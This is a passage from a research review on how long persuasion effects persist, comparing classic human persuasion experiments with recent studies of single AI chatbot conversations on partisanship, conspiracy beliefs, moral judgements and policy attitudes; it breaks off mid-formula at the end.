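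Tappin and Hewitt's own experiment tested a much lighter treatment, the positions of Trump and Obama on five policies. The retention ratio after three days was 48% and similar for each policy, but its 95% interval ran from 10% to 84%. In one of Coppock's experiments, endorsements by party leaders had no remaining effect after ten days. Tappin and Hewitt suggest that the influence of party positions may disappear between the third and the tenth day. They also note that their experiment showed the leaders' photographs, and that Trump is probably more polarising than John McCain, who featured in Coppock's.

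The two results may not conflict. The immediate effect of the endorsements was small, so Coppock's estimate of −3% has a standard error of 48 points. The true figure could be 48%, as in the other experiment, or even 90%.

### Doorstep conversations about prejudice

For *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla worked with 56 canvassers who spoke to 501 voters at their doors in South Florida. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers encouraged voters in the treated group to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to compare it with what transgender people experience. The control group talked about recycling. Prejudice fell in the treated group and was still lower three months later. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and remained higher after voters had seen opposing arguments. Politeness towards the canvasser is an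 unlikely explanation because the surveys appeared unrelated to the canvassing.

Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the first experiment, canvassers who only presented arguments had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, voters' attitudes changed by a small amount, 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted for at least four months. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a change of 2 points.

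The 2016 experiment first measured its effect three days after the conversation, so it could not detect any earlier fading, and these results do not establish that nearly 100% of the initial effect lasted. If an effect fell from 10 pp to 5 pp within three days and then stayed there, a panel that started on the third day would show no decay, while one that started within minutes would show a retention ratio of 50%. The effect of Coppock's newspaper articles barely changed after the tenth day, so it might have looked permanent to someone who first measured it then.

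### Conversations across political divides

Other conversations have had large effects that did not last. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Cross-Partisan Conversations for Reducing Affective Polarization* (2022), Santoro and Broockman paired supporters of opposing American parties for video calls. Strangers who told each other about their perfect day felt much warmer towards the other party afterwards, but the effect faded with time. Conversations about their disagreements had no effect even at first.

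In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, de Jong (2024) matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute text discussions about immigration or redistribution. The discussions did not change opinions on those issues, but they raised both sympathy for the other party's voters and willingness to discuss politics with them by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale. Two to three weeks later, the effect on sympathy was 0.19 points and no longer statistically significant, while the effect on willingness to talk was 0.53 points and still significant.

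The retention ratios are therefore about 16% and 45%, for the same conversations and after the same delay. The intervals around the two later effects overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The organisation that ran the discussion platform also wanted every participant to have a discussion, so the control group had theirs as soon as they had answered the questions, which left no untreated group two to three weeks later. De Jong instead compared the treated group's late answers with the control group's original ones, so the estimated effect would include the influence of any event in the meantime that changed how voters saw the other party.

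Tausch, Birtel and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers*, but with a much smaller sample. They arranged video calls for 60 pairs, each with one supporter and one opponent of Brexit. The partners first got to know each other and ended with a joint task. In between, the treated pairs explained their views on Brexit, while the control pairs discussed Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's departure from the royal family and never learned that they disagreed about Brexit. Immediately after the call, discussing Brexit had raised warmth towards the other side by 9.6 points on a 0–100 scale. About a month later, they found no significant effect on any outcome.

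All 120 participants completed the last survey, so dropout did not bias the result. But in a sample this small, "no significant effect" is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared. The standard error of the immediate effect was 3.45 points. If the estimate a month later was equally precise, an effect would have had to reach about 6.8 points, or 70% of the original, to be significant. The experiment would probably have missed an effect half the original size. The participants were also unusually conciliatory. Of the 586 people who answered the first survey, those who declined to continue had identified more strongly with their own side and felt more hostile towards the other.

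### Fact-checks

Corrections of false claims have a more limited aim than most persuasion, since they are meant to change a belief about only one fact. In *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada*, Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks during the pandemic made people less likely to believe the false claims they addressed, especially in the groups most inclined to believe them. In later surveys of the same people, the effect had disappeared, even among those who had seen fact-checks repeatedly.

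Facts therefore do not always outlast other kinds of message, although the results on capital punishment might suggest that they do. One possible reason for the difference is that people probably kept hearing the same false claims during the pandemic, whereas few of Coppock's participants are likely to have come across another article about the Amtrak railway. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

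### Testing the claim that persuasion fades

The table lists the results in order of delay. Where researchers reported no retention ratio, the figure is their later effect divided by their earlier one. The two effects were not always measured in exactly the same people.

| Delay | Study | Message or conversation | First effect, later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Tappin and Hewitt | Party leaders' positions | about 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, about half of that | 48% (interval 10% to 84%) |
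| 1 week | Gerber and colleagues | Television advertising, Texas | 4.73 pp, −0.17 pp | about 0% |
| 1 week | de Vreese | News about EU strategy | 0.44, 0.02 (5-point scale) | 5% |
| 10 days | Coppock | Economists' views | – | 15% (SE 4) |
| 10 days | Coppock | All 18 experiments | – | 44% (SE 2) |
| 10 days | Coppock | Evidence on capital punishment | – | 93% (SE 8) |
| 2 weeks | Lecheler and de Vreese | Economic benefits of EU enlargement | 1.1, 0.81 (7-point scale) | 74% |
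| 2–3 weeks | de Jong | Party discussion: sympathy | 1.19, 0.19 (11-point scale) | 16% |
| 2–3 weeks | de Jong | Party discussion: willingness to talk | 1.19, 0.53 (11-point scale) | 45% |
| 3 weeks | Tewksbury and colleagues | Opposing stories about hog farms | 24.1 pp, 25.2 pp | 105% |
| 30 days | Coppock | Newspaper opinion articles | – | 50% (SE 2) |
| about 1 month | Tausch and colleagues | Conversation about Brexit | 9.6 points, not significant (0–100 scale) | unclear |
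| 6 weeks | *How Quickly We Forget* | Presidential advertising, 2000 | – | 5% to 10% |
| 3 months | Broockman and Kalla | Doorstep conversation | first measured after 3 days | still present, no ratio |
| 4 months | Kalla and Broockman | Doorstep conversation | later effect 0.08 standard deviations | still present, no ratio |

Where both the initial and later effects are known, the later one is nearly always smaller. The one clear exception, the study using stories about hog farms, compared two opposing messages without a neutral group. The share of the initial effect that remains ranges from none to almost all, so knowing that persuasion usually fades is almost no help in predicting how much will be left.

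Differences in delay explain little of this range. Within a single study, less of the effect usually remains as time passes, but across the table, longer delays don't consistently go with smaller remaining shares. Opinion articles had as much of their effect left after 30 days as party positions had after three days, while the Texas advertisements had lost all of theirs within a week. Coppock's 18 experiments are the best test because they all used a delay of about ten days, and their ratios still ranged from around zero to over 90%.

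Sampling error accounts for only about one eighth of the variation in his results. If all 18 messages had the same true retention ratio, Cochran's Q, the standard measure of disagreement between estimates, would be about 17. His published figures give about 130. The one-eighth figure is approximate because it relies on rounded standard errors and because ratios are unstable when the immediate effect is small. But the gap between 15% for the economists' views and 93% for capital punishment is nearly nine times its standard error, so those two messages did differ in retention.

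How long an effect lasts may also depend on the participants. Coppock ran three of the experiments both on Mechanical Turk and with a nationally representative sample. Arguments about free trade retained 49% of their effect on Mechanical Turk and 12% in the national sample, and statements by conservative senators retained 60% and 21%. Articles about political polarization retained less on Mechanical Turk (22%) than in the national sample (28%). The two large gaps are both of borderline statistical significance, so it remains unclear whether the same message's effect lasts longer in one group than in another.

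De Jong's results suggest that the choice of outcome also makes a difference, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the topic and the opposition. The advertising studies measured opinions of candidates, whose opponents were trying to win the same voters. In the most contested states in 2000, the two presidential campaigns together bought close to 40 viewings per person per day in the last weeks. The doorstep experiments measured feelings about a group of people, and the fact-checking experiments measured belief in particular claims. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the outcome, the topic and the opposing messages within one experiment and follow everyone for the same time.

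Selective reporting can make effects look more or less lasting than they are. Coppock reports that Mutz and Reeves (2005) found that uncivil political debates on video lowered trust in politics by 0.44 standard deviations. They stated that the difference was no longer significant a month later but did not report its size, so nobody can calculate the ratio of the later effect to the initial one from their article. If researchers leave out small late effects more often than large ones, an average of the published ratios will be too high. But readers who take "not significant" to mean "gone" will conclude that more effects have disappeared than actually have, particularly in small studies such as the one on Brexit.

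Researchers may also miss effects that appear late, because they have little reason to pay for a follow-up when they find no effect immediately after a message. This is probably a minor problem. Coppock followed up every comparison in his experiments, and no effect that was absent at first became significant later. He also reported all 18 experiments, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the differences between them. It is unknown how much selective reporting has affected the wider literature.

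An evaluator who wants a human baseline should therefore use the study that best matches the system's topic, outcome and delay, rather than an overall average. For a written argument about a policy, the newspaper articles suggest that about half of the effect will remain after a month. For support for a candidate in a contested election, it is more realistic to expect a few per cent of the effect to remain after six weeks. No study is a good match for longer delays. The doorstep experiments lasted three to four months but have no ratio that starts within minutes of the conversation, and none of the ratios in the table covers more than six weeks.

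## How long the effects of AI conversations last

Researchers have measured the effects of single conversations with AI one week to ten months later. The share of the effect that remains varies about as widely as it does for human persuasion. Increased warmth towards the other political party had mostly disappeared after a week, while reduced belief in conspiracy theories had hardly faded after two months. In the longest follow-up, on policy attitudes, 14% of the effect remained after a median of ten months.

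### Warmth towards political opponents after one week

Many Americans avoid talking to supporters of the other party, so Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, let them talk to a chatbot that played one. In their largest follow-up experiment, 1,104 Democrats exchanged text messages with a chatbot for five minutes. The treated group asked it about environmental policy, and it answered as a typical Republican. The control group debated with it whether cats or dogs are better. Immediately afterwards, the treated group rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly on a 0–100 scale than the control group did. A week later, 924 participants answered again, and the difference was 1.03 points (95% interval −0.41 to 2.47).

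The retention ratio is therefore about 11%. Dividing the interval by the immediate effect gives a range from −4% to 25%, so people could have lost anywhere from three quarters of the effect to all of it.

The average may be a poor summary here, because many participants rated Republicans at or near zero. Lira Luttges and colleagues therefore also ranked the participants by warmth and compared the ranks of the two groups. By this measure, a statistically significant 21% of the effect remained. They had planned a rank-based check in advance, but not the adjustment for baseline warmth that they used in it. When they added the follow-up of an earlier experiment, the remaining effect was 0.12 standard deviations, down from about half a standard deviation at first. The remaining warmth appeared mainly among the most extreme partisans, although they did not differ significantly from moderates in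 the main experiment. Most of the effect had faded in all of these analyses, which differ only on whether a small part was still measurable.

Conversations between people have produced a similar result. In de Jong's experiment with British voters, 16% of the effect on sympathy for the other party's voters remained after two to three weeks. These figures are no evidence that a chatbot's effect on this outcome fades unusually fast or slowly.

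### Humility and moral judgements after two weeks

Two experiments with a follow-up after about two weeks found no decay. The first is reported in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 led 200 participants through a twelve-minute conversation about accepting that one may be wrong. The participants explained the idea in their own words, applied it to given situations and then came up with their own examples. Another 200 participants talked to the same model for just as long about the American medical system, firefighters or pets. Everyone rated six statements about themselves, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong," on a seven-point scale.

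The conversation raised the average rating by 0.187 points relative to the control group, and the effect was the same after 14 days. That is a small change, about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. In the treated group, 14.5% of participants improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

It is less clear what lasted. The conversation taught participants that intellectual humility is good, and the questionnaire then asked how humble they were. Someone who remembered the lesson could give humbler answers two weeks later without thinking any differently. The paper cites evidence that people's wish to look good has little influence on their answers to such questionnaires, but the influence may be stronger just after a lesson on the subject. The experiment included no task in which participants had to show humility.

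Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied how people judge wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. In a within-subject experiment at the University of Hong Kong, 53 participants rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a neutral chatbot, so each participant served as their own control. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated the same acts again.

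The chatbot argued that an act was less serious if the participant had rated it above the midpoint of 5, and more serious if the rating was below 5. All 47 returning participants had discussed at least one act they had rated above 5. Their average rating of these acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and to 6.81 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over time. But ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell, by 0.03 points immediately and 0.20 points at the follow-up. Subtracting these declines leaves an effect of 0.47 points at both times, so the retention ratio is 100% and the effect did not grow.

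A more serious problem is regression to the mean. When people rate something twice, very high ratings tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise, because chance contributed to the extreme ratings. The chatbot always argued in the direction the ratings would have moved anyway. The participants' average initial rating was 6.06. If two ratings of the same act have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), acts rated 7.48 would fall by 0.2 × (7.48 − 6.06), or about 0.3 points, without any persuasion, which is more than half of the observed fall. This change would also look permanent, because it is complete by the second rating and does not reverse.

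The neutral conversations are a weak control for regression to the mean, because they covered acts with high and low ratings together, and the changes in the two directions largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The most convincing comparison would be with neutral conversations about acts whose initial ratings were equally extreme.

Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot's modest overall effect on these ratings was detectable immediately but not two weeks later. With 47 participants, this is weak evidence that the effect faded, but a lasting change in one answer may not extend to a closely related one.

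### Policies and candidates after one month

Larger experiments on political attitudes found substantial decay. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and this remaining effect was clearly different from zero. The control group had not had a persuasive conversation.

The same experiment tested a 200-word persuasive text that participants only read. The conversation was 2.94 pp (41%) more persuasive than the text, which implies immediate effects of about 10 pp for the conversation and 7 pp for the text. About 4 pp of the conversation's effect would have remained after a month. Newspaper opinion articles retained about half of their effect over the same period in Coppock's experiment, so the effects of AI conversations do not appear to last longer than those of good written arguments by people. This comparison is rough because the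 topics and participants differed.

During the 2024 American presidential campaign, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The conversations changed participants' preference between the two candidates by a few points on a scale from 0 to 100. According to a referee's summary of the follow-up in the manuscript, about one third of the effect remained more than a month later.

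One third is much more than the 5% to 10% of the effect of presidential advertising in 2000 that remained after six weeks, but the estimates are not directly comparable. Lin and colleagues compared two opposing persuaders without a neutral group. In their supplement, they analyse persistence by relating each participant's change between the start of the experiment and the follow-up to that participant's change during the conversation, which is different from calculating a retention ratio.

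That relationship can be strong even if the conversation had no effect. Suppose nobody's attitude changes, but each of the three answers contains an independent random error (e₀, e₁ and e₂) with variance v. The change during the conversation is then e₁ − e₀, and the change by the follow-up is e₂ − e₀. Both contain the error in the first answer, so they are correlated:

slope = Cov(e₂ − e₀, e₁ − e₀) ÷ Var(e₁ − e₀) = v ÷ 2v = 0.5

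Someone who read this slope as a retention ratio would conclude that half of an effect had lasted even if there was no effect to begin with. In the analysis that doesn't adjust for the first answer, Lin and colleagues report slopes of 0.54 to 0.67 for likelihood of voting and choice of candidate. Three of the four 95% intervals include 0.5.

Their main analysis adjusts for the first answer, a choice they support with simulations, but this adjustment would not solve the problem in the simple example above. If attitudes are stable, the answers before and after the conversation predict the follow-up answer equally well, so the regression splits the weight between them and the slope stays close to one half. An evaluator should therefore rely on the retention ratio, which compares randomly assigned groups. Random errors in individual answers make this ratio less precise, but they do not create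 a lasting effect where none exists.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known lasting effect of an AI conversation is a reduction in people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, responding to the participant's reasons. In the two experiments, belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and the reduction faded little over two months.

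*Just the Facts*, a follow-up paper by the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), confirms that the immediate effect is real. In one of its experiments, which used the newer GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among the 336 people who discussed their conspiracy theory with the AI. It fell by only 1.4 points among the 203 who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. Everyone in both groups started with a rating of at least 50, so this small fall also shows how much regression to the mean contributed. The moral-judgement experiment would have benefited from a control group selected in the same way.

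Costello and colleagues also varied the conversation to find out why it reduced belief. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by only 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned arguments. Making the AI's answers about half as long, presenting the conversation as a debate or warning participants about the AI's aim made no detectable difference. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so these results explain much of the immediate effect but do not establish that evidence also made the original effect last.

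AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note, citing another 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues. The two-month result cannbe applied to this case, because the facts people come across later may support giving up a false belief but contradict a newly adopted one.

### Policy attitudes and donations after five to ten months

The September 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues covers three experiments on British policy issues. The persuaders were six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and humans ranging from ordinary online workers to world champions in debating and professional fundraisers. The researchers told the AI models to rely on information, because earlier work had found this strategy the most effective.

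For each issue they had discussed, 2,782 participants again rated their agreement with the same three statements. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the later effects.

| | Immediate effect | Effect after a median of 10 months | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, compared with neutral chat | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders, compared with neutral chat | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
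| AI, compared with human persuaders | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

AI conversations had a small effect that was still detectable many months later. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, although its interval extends up to 1.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the immediate effect.

The experiments do not perfectly isolate the effect of one conversation. The 4,055 original participants had 16,088 conversations, or about four each, usually on different issues. Some discussed the same issue in more than one experiment, so their follow-up answers may reflect two conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that repeated participation did not explain their immediate results, but it matters more for the late effect, where a difference of 1 pp is half of the total.

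A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or a neutral chatbot, 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About 4.5 months later, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on the second donation.

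The difference between AI and fundraisers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence at the follow-up, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so between none and about a third of the original difference may have remained. The control group was small, with 341 people in the first session, and the interval for the AI's immediate effect extended about 4.7 pence on each side of the estimate. If the follow-up estimate was equally precise, the study could have detected a lasting effect only if more than a fifth of the original effect remained.

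The second donation was also a different decision from the first, because some participants may have felt that they had already given to the charity. That would hide a lasting change in their view of it.

### Whether AI's effects last longer than those of human persuaders

The published intervals do not show that a larger share of AI's effect lasts, although the estimates are 14% for AI and 5% for human persuaders. If the immediate effects are exact, retention lies between about 3% and 26% for AI and between about −15% (−1.1 ÷ 7.3) and 26% (1.9 ÷ 7.3) for human persuaders.

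The range for AI lies entirely within the range for humans, but two estimates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. Equal retention would fit all the results. If both effects retained 14%, the late effect would be 1.8 pp for AI and 1.0 pp for humans, a difference of 0.8 pp. All three values lie within the published intervals.

A more exact calculation must account for both effects being measured against the same control group. If that group happened to give high ratings at the follow-up, both late effects would come out too low. The direct comparison between AI and humans does not depend on the control group, so its interval is narrower than the other two. The widths of the three intervals imply standard errors of about 0.74 pp for the AI's late effect, 0.77 pp for the humans' and 0.48 pp for the difference, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the first two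 errors.

With these figures, retention is about 9 percentage points higher for AI than for humans, with a standard error of about 7 and a 95% interval from −4 to 23. Including uncertainty in the immediate effects would change this interval somewhat. The result is compatible with equal retention, much better retention for AI, or slightly better retention for humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI retained "at least as large a share" of its effect. The estimates support this, but the interval does not quite rule out a smaller share. It is evidence against AI's effects fading much faster. The researchers had a reason to expect faster fading, because the AI sent long messages almost instantly and people may have had little chance to examine its claims critically. Earlier research suggests that attitudes formed with less thought tend to fade sooner.

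The AI's remaining absolute advantage is much better supported. After a median of ten months, AI was 1.5 percentage points more persuasive than humans, and the whole interval is above zero. This advantage could come entirely from AI's larger immediate effect, if the same share of both effects lasted. AI ranked above humans both immediately and months later, but this comparison of broad categories does not show whether individual messages from the same AI would also keep their ranking.

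### Why conspiracy beliefs lasted and policy attitudes faded

The table lists the follow-ups in order of delay. Effects are differences from a control group unless it says otherwise.

| Delay | Study | Outcome | Immediate effect, later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans | 9.75, 1.03 points (0–100 scale) | 11% (21% by ranks) |
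| 14 days | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Self-rated humility | 0.187, 0.187 points (7-point scale) | about 100% |
| 14–16 days | Teng and colleagues | More lenient moral judgements | 0.47, 0.47 points (9-point scale) | about 100%, but possible regression to the mean |
| 1 month | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy attitudes | about 10 pp, about 4 pp | 36% to 42% |
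| over 1 month | Lin and colleagues | Preference between Harris and Trump | a few points, – (opposing persuaders) | about one third |
| 2 months | Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy beliefs | 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, – | little decay |
| about 4.5 months | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donations, AI compared with fundraisers | 14.7, 1.4 pence | 10% (−15% to 34%) |
| 5–10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy attitudes | 12.9 pp, 1.9 pp | 14% (3% to 26%) |

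The effect on policy attitudes had shrunk by more than half after one month, while the effect on conspiracy beliefs had shrunk little after two, so the length of the delay does not explain the difference. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because the control group in the 2026 conspiracy experiment barely changed.

The amount of evidence in the conversation is not enough to explain it either. The AI made about 26 factual claims per conversation in the standard version of the 2026 conspiracy experiment and about 37 in the first two policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The two teams counted claims differently, but the policy conversations clearly did not lack facts. Costello and colleagues showed that evidence matters for the immediate effect on conspiracy beliefs. To test whether it also matters for how long the effect lasts, an experiment would have to follow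 up both people whose AI used evidence and people whose AI did not.

Another possible explanation is that the AI answered each participant's own reasons for believing the conspiracy theory. A person who has learned that a piece of evidence is false may have no reason to return to it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of personalising conversations about policy, including giving the AI the person's own explanation of their view. Personalisation increased the immediate effect on policy attitudes by only 0.43 percentage points on average, but these results don't show whether it makes a change last longer.

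How researchers measured conspiracy beliefs could also matter. Participants often rated a statement that included their own evidence for the conspiracy. They may have accepted that this evidence was wrong while still believing in the conspiracy, and such a limited concession might be easy to maintain. Costello and colleagues tested this by leaving the evidence out of the statement for some participants. The immediate reduction in belief was no smaller for this group (13.3 points, compared with 10.9 for the others), which makes the explanation less likely. The researchers did not repeat the comparison after a delay.

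What people hear after the conversation may matter more. The effects that faded concerned parties, candidates and policies, which people often hear about in the news and in campaigns. Conspiracy theories about past events, personal humility and the morality of invented situations get less attention. Opposing messages may have weakened the effects, as with the fact-checks during the pandemic. But the experiments also differ in participants, questions and quality, and none varied what participants heard afterwards.

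In their 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants whether friends and family agreed with their conspiracy theory. The immediate effect was not detectably smaller among people whose friends and family agreed more. But if other people restore a belief, they do so in the days and weeks after the conversation. Making the same comparison after two months would be a much better test, because it would show whether the effect fades faster among people who keep hearing that the theory is true.

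## Predicting which changes will last

When a message is delivered, an evaluator has only the message and people's first reactions to it, and can't know what they will hear afterward. Psychologists have argued that a change lasts longer if people thought about the arguments, if they remember them, or if they made up their minds while listening. Each explanation has some evidence to support it, but none predicts well how long a particular message's effect will last.

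### Thinking about the arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the best-known explanation, the elaboration-likelihood model, in 1986. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about a message. People who are able and motivated to think about an issue weigh the arguments and base their attitude on the thoughts they have while doing so. People who lack the time, knowledge or interest rely on a cue instead, such as whether the speaker is an expert. According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes formed by thinking through arguments last longer than those formed from cues.

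Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 data sets in which people received a message from either a credible or an untrustworthy source and reported their attitudes at least twice. The credible source was initially more persuasive by 0.35 standard deviations. About two weeks later, the difference was 0.21, or 60% of the original.

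At first, the source made the most difference to people who had no earlier attitude to the topic and received the message only once, so had little else to judge it by. This difference fell from 0.78 to 0.27 standard deviations, leaving 35%. Among such people who received the message repeatedly, it fell only from 0.53 to 0.37, leaving 70%. This fits the model, because repetition gives people more opportunity to think.

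But the delays differed greatly. In seven of the ten data sets with a single exposure, people gave both answers on the same day, while in 12 of the 14 with repetition, the second answer came at least two weeks later. The 35% is therefore mainly evidence that the influence of a source can fade within a day. One experiment from 1971 allows a fairer comparison, because everyone answered again after four weeks. Among people who received the message once, the effect of the source fell from 1.62 to 0.39 standard deviations. Among those who received it five times, it fell only from 1.38 to 1.29. Each comparison included only 38 people, and repetition also helps people memorise a message, so the result does not show that thinking caused the difference.

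There is less evidence that arguments last. Kumkale and colleagues also examined 16 data sets in which people received arguments without learning anything about the source. These people's agreement fell by only 0.07 standard deviations, which is not significantly different from zero, but this figure does not include a comparison with a control group. In an overlapping analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that agreement fell by 0.11 among people who received only arguments and rose by 0.08 among people who received no message. Relative to the people who received no message, agreement therefore fell by about 0.19, slightly more than the average loss of 0.15 in the effect of the source. The 0.19 is imprecise because the two groups come from partly different experiments, but it gives little reason to believe that arguments generally outlast cues.

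Coppock's experiments are no clearer. The economists' views, which work largely as a cue, lost much more of their effect than the graphs of research on capital punishment did. But the effect of the senators' statements, also a cue, held up fairly well among online workers. A direct test would vary how much people think about the same arguments and then track their opinions for weeks. The older experiments rarely varied even the strength of the arguments, so they can't replace such a test.

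### Remembering the message

A simpler explanation is that an effect fades as people forget the message. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that tested this explanation with 11,759 participants. The researchers studied inoculation, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example of the manipulation.

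In the first experiment, participants read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change. Immediately afterward, or about 8 or 29 days later, they saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated how many scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Another experiment used a game in which players spread invented misinformation, and three used short videos about emotionally manipulative language. The table shows differences from a control group, measured in standard deviations.

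| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

After 29 days, the text retained 38% of its effect and the video retained 78%. The video had by far the smallest effect at first, but after a month its effect was close to the text's. The experiments measured different outcomes, so this does not establish that the effects of video last longer.

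The result for video is also less secure than it looks. Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that video can remain effective for a month, but they write in their discussion that its effect lost significance within two weeks. The 29-day figure comes from an experiment in which participants took a test right after watching, which the researchers consider a way to strengthen the effect. People who watch a video on social media don't usually take a test afterwards.

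Maertens and colleagues tested participants' memory of the text, game or video with multiple-choice questions. Those who remembered more were better at resisting misinformation, and memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. But attentive or knowledgeable participants may both remember more and resist better, without the memory causing the resistance.

The booster messages provide a stronger test because the researchers randomly chose who would receive one about ten days after the start. Reading the climate text a second time raised memory at 29 days by 0.74 standard deviations compared with reading it once. Resistance rose by 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A second game raised memory by 0.54 standard deviations, and its players showed no significant resistance at 29 days.

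In the last video experiment, some participants saw the original video again and others saw a shorter reminder of its lesson. Compared with participants who received no booster, those who saw the video again scored 0.66 points higher on memory, and those who saw the reminder scored 0.54 points higher. On the ability to recognise manipulation, the reminder group scored 0.64 points above the control group, the repeated-video group 0.36 points above it, and the group without a booster 0.34 points above it. Repeating the video therefore improved memory the most but hardly changed people's ability to recognise manipulation. Memory probably matters, but a memory test is an uncertain guide to how much of an effect is left.

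### Stories and statistics

If memory matters, formats that are easier to remember should have longer-lasting effects. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared stories about individual cases with statistics that summarise many cases. According to the published abstract, the effect of statistics on people's beliefs fell by 73% within a day and that of stories by 32%, which gives retention ratios of 27% for statistics and 68% for stories.

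The proposed cause is interference, where similar memories make each other harder to recall. Someone who has read several percentages in a week may confuse them, while a story about one person's experience has details that set it apart. Participants recalled a statistic better when the researchers gave them prompts that linked it to its context. This suggests that some of the statistics were still in memory but hard to retrieve.

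After a day, 68% of a story's effect remains and 27% of a statistic's. These percentages alone do not prove that stories overtake statistics, because they are shares of two different starting effects. Statistics must start out at least 0.68 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.5 times, as strong as stories to still be ahead by then. If a statistic moves a belief by 15 points and a story by 10, about 4 and 7 points remain. According to a database summary of the article by Graeber and colleagues, statistics have the stronger initial effect, and in a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the three economists write that stories have the stronger effect in the long run. Together these statements imply that the ranking reverses, in which case a system rewarded for its effect on the day would favour the wrong format.

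The contrast between the formats does not always hold. The capital punishment graphs in Coppock's experiments were also statistics, yet their effect had barely shrunk after ten days. His participants could forget the exact numbers and still believe that capital punishment does or does not deter crime. A statistic's effect may fade quickly when people need the number itself to answer and last when they need only its message, but neither set of experiments tested this.

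People's confidence is not a reliable sign that a story is right. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that participants were more confident in their beliefs after false stories than after false figures, even though the false stories left their beliefs further from what the evidence justified.

### Updating at once or rebuilding from memory

People can forget an argument and still keep the opinion it gave them. Hill and his colleagues use this possibility to explain why most of the effect of campaign advertising disappears within days while a little lasts for weeks. Some voters update a running judgment of the candidate when they see an advertisement, and they can keep that judgment after forgetting the advertisement. Others form an opinion only when an interviewer asks, using whatever they still remember, so the advertisement stops affecting their opinion once it no longer comes to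 mind.

Suppose a share q of the initial effect comes from running judgments that never fade, and the rest disappears within days:

retention ratio after six weeks = q

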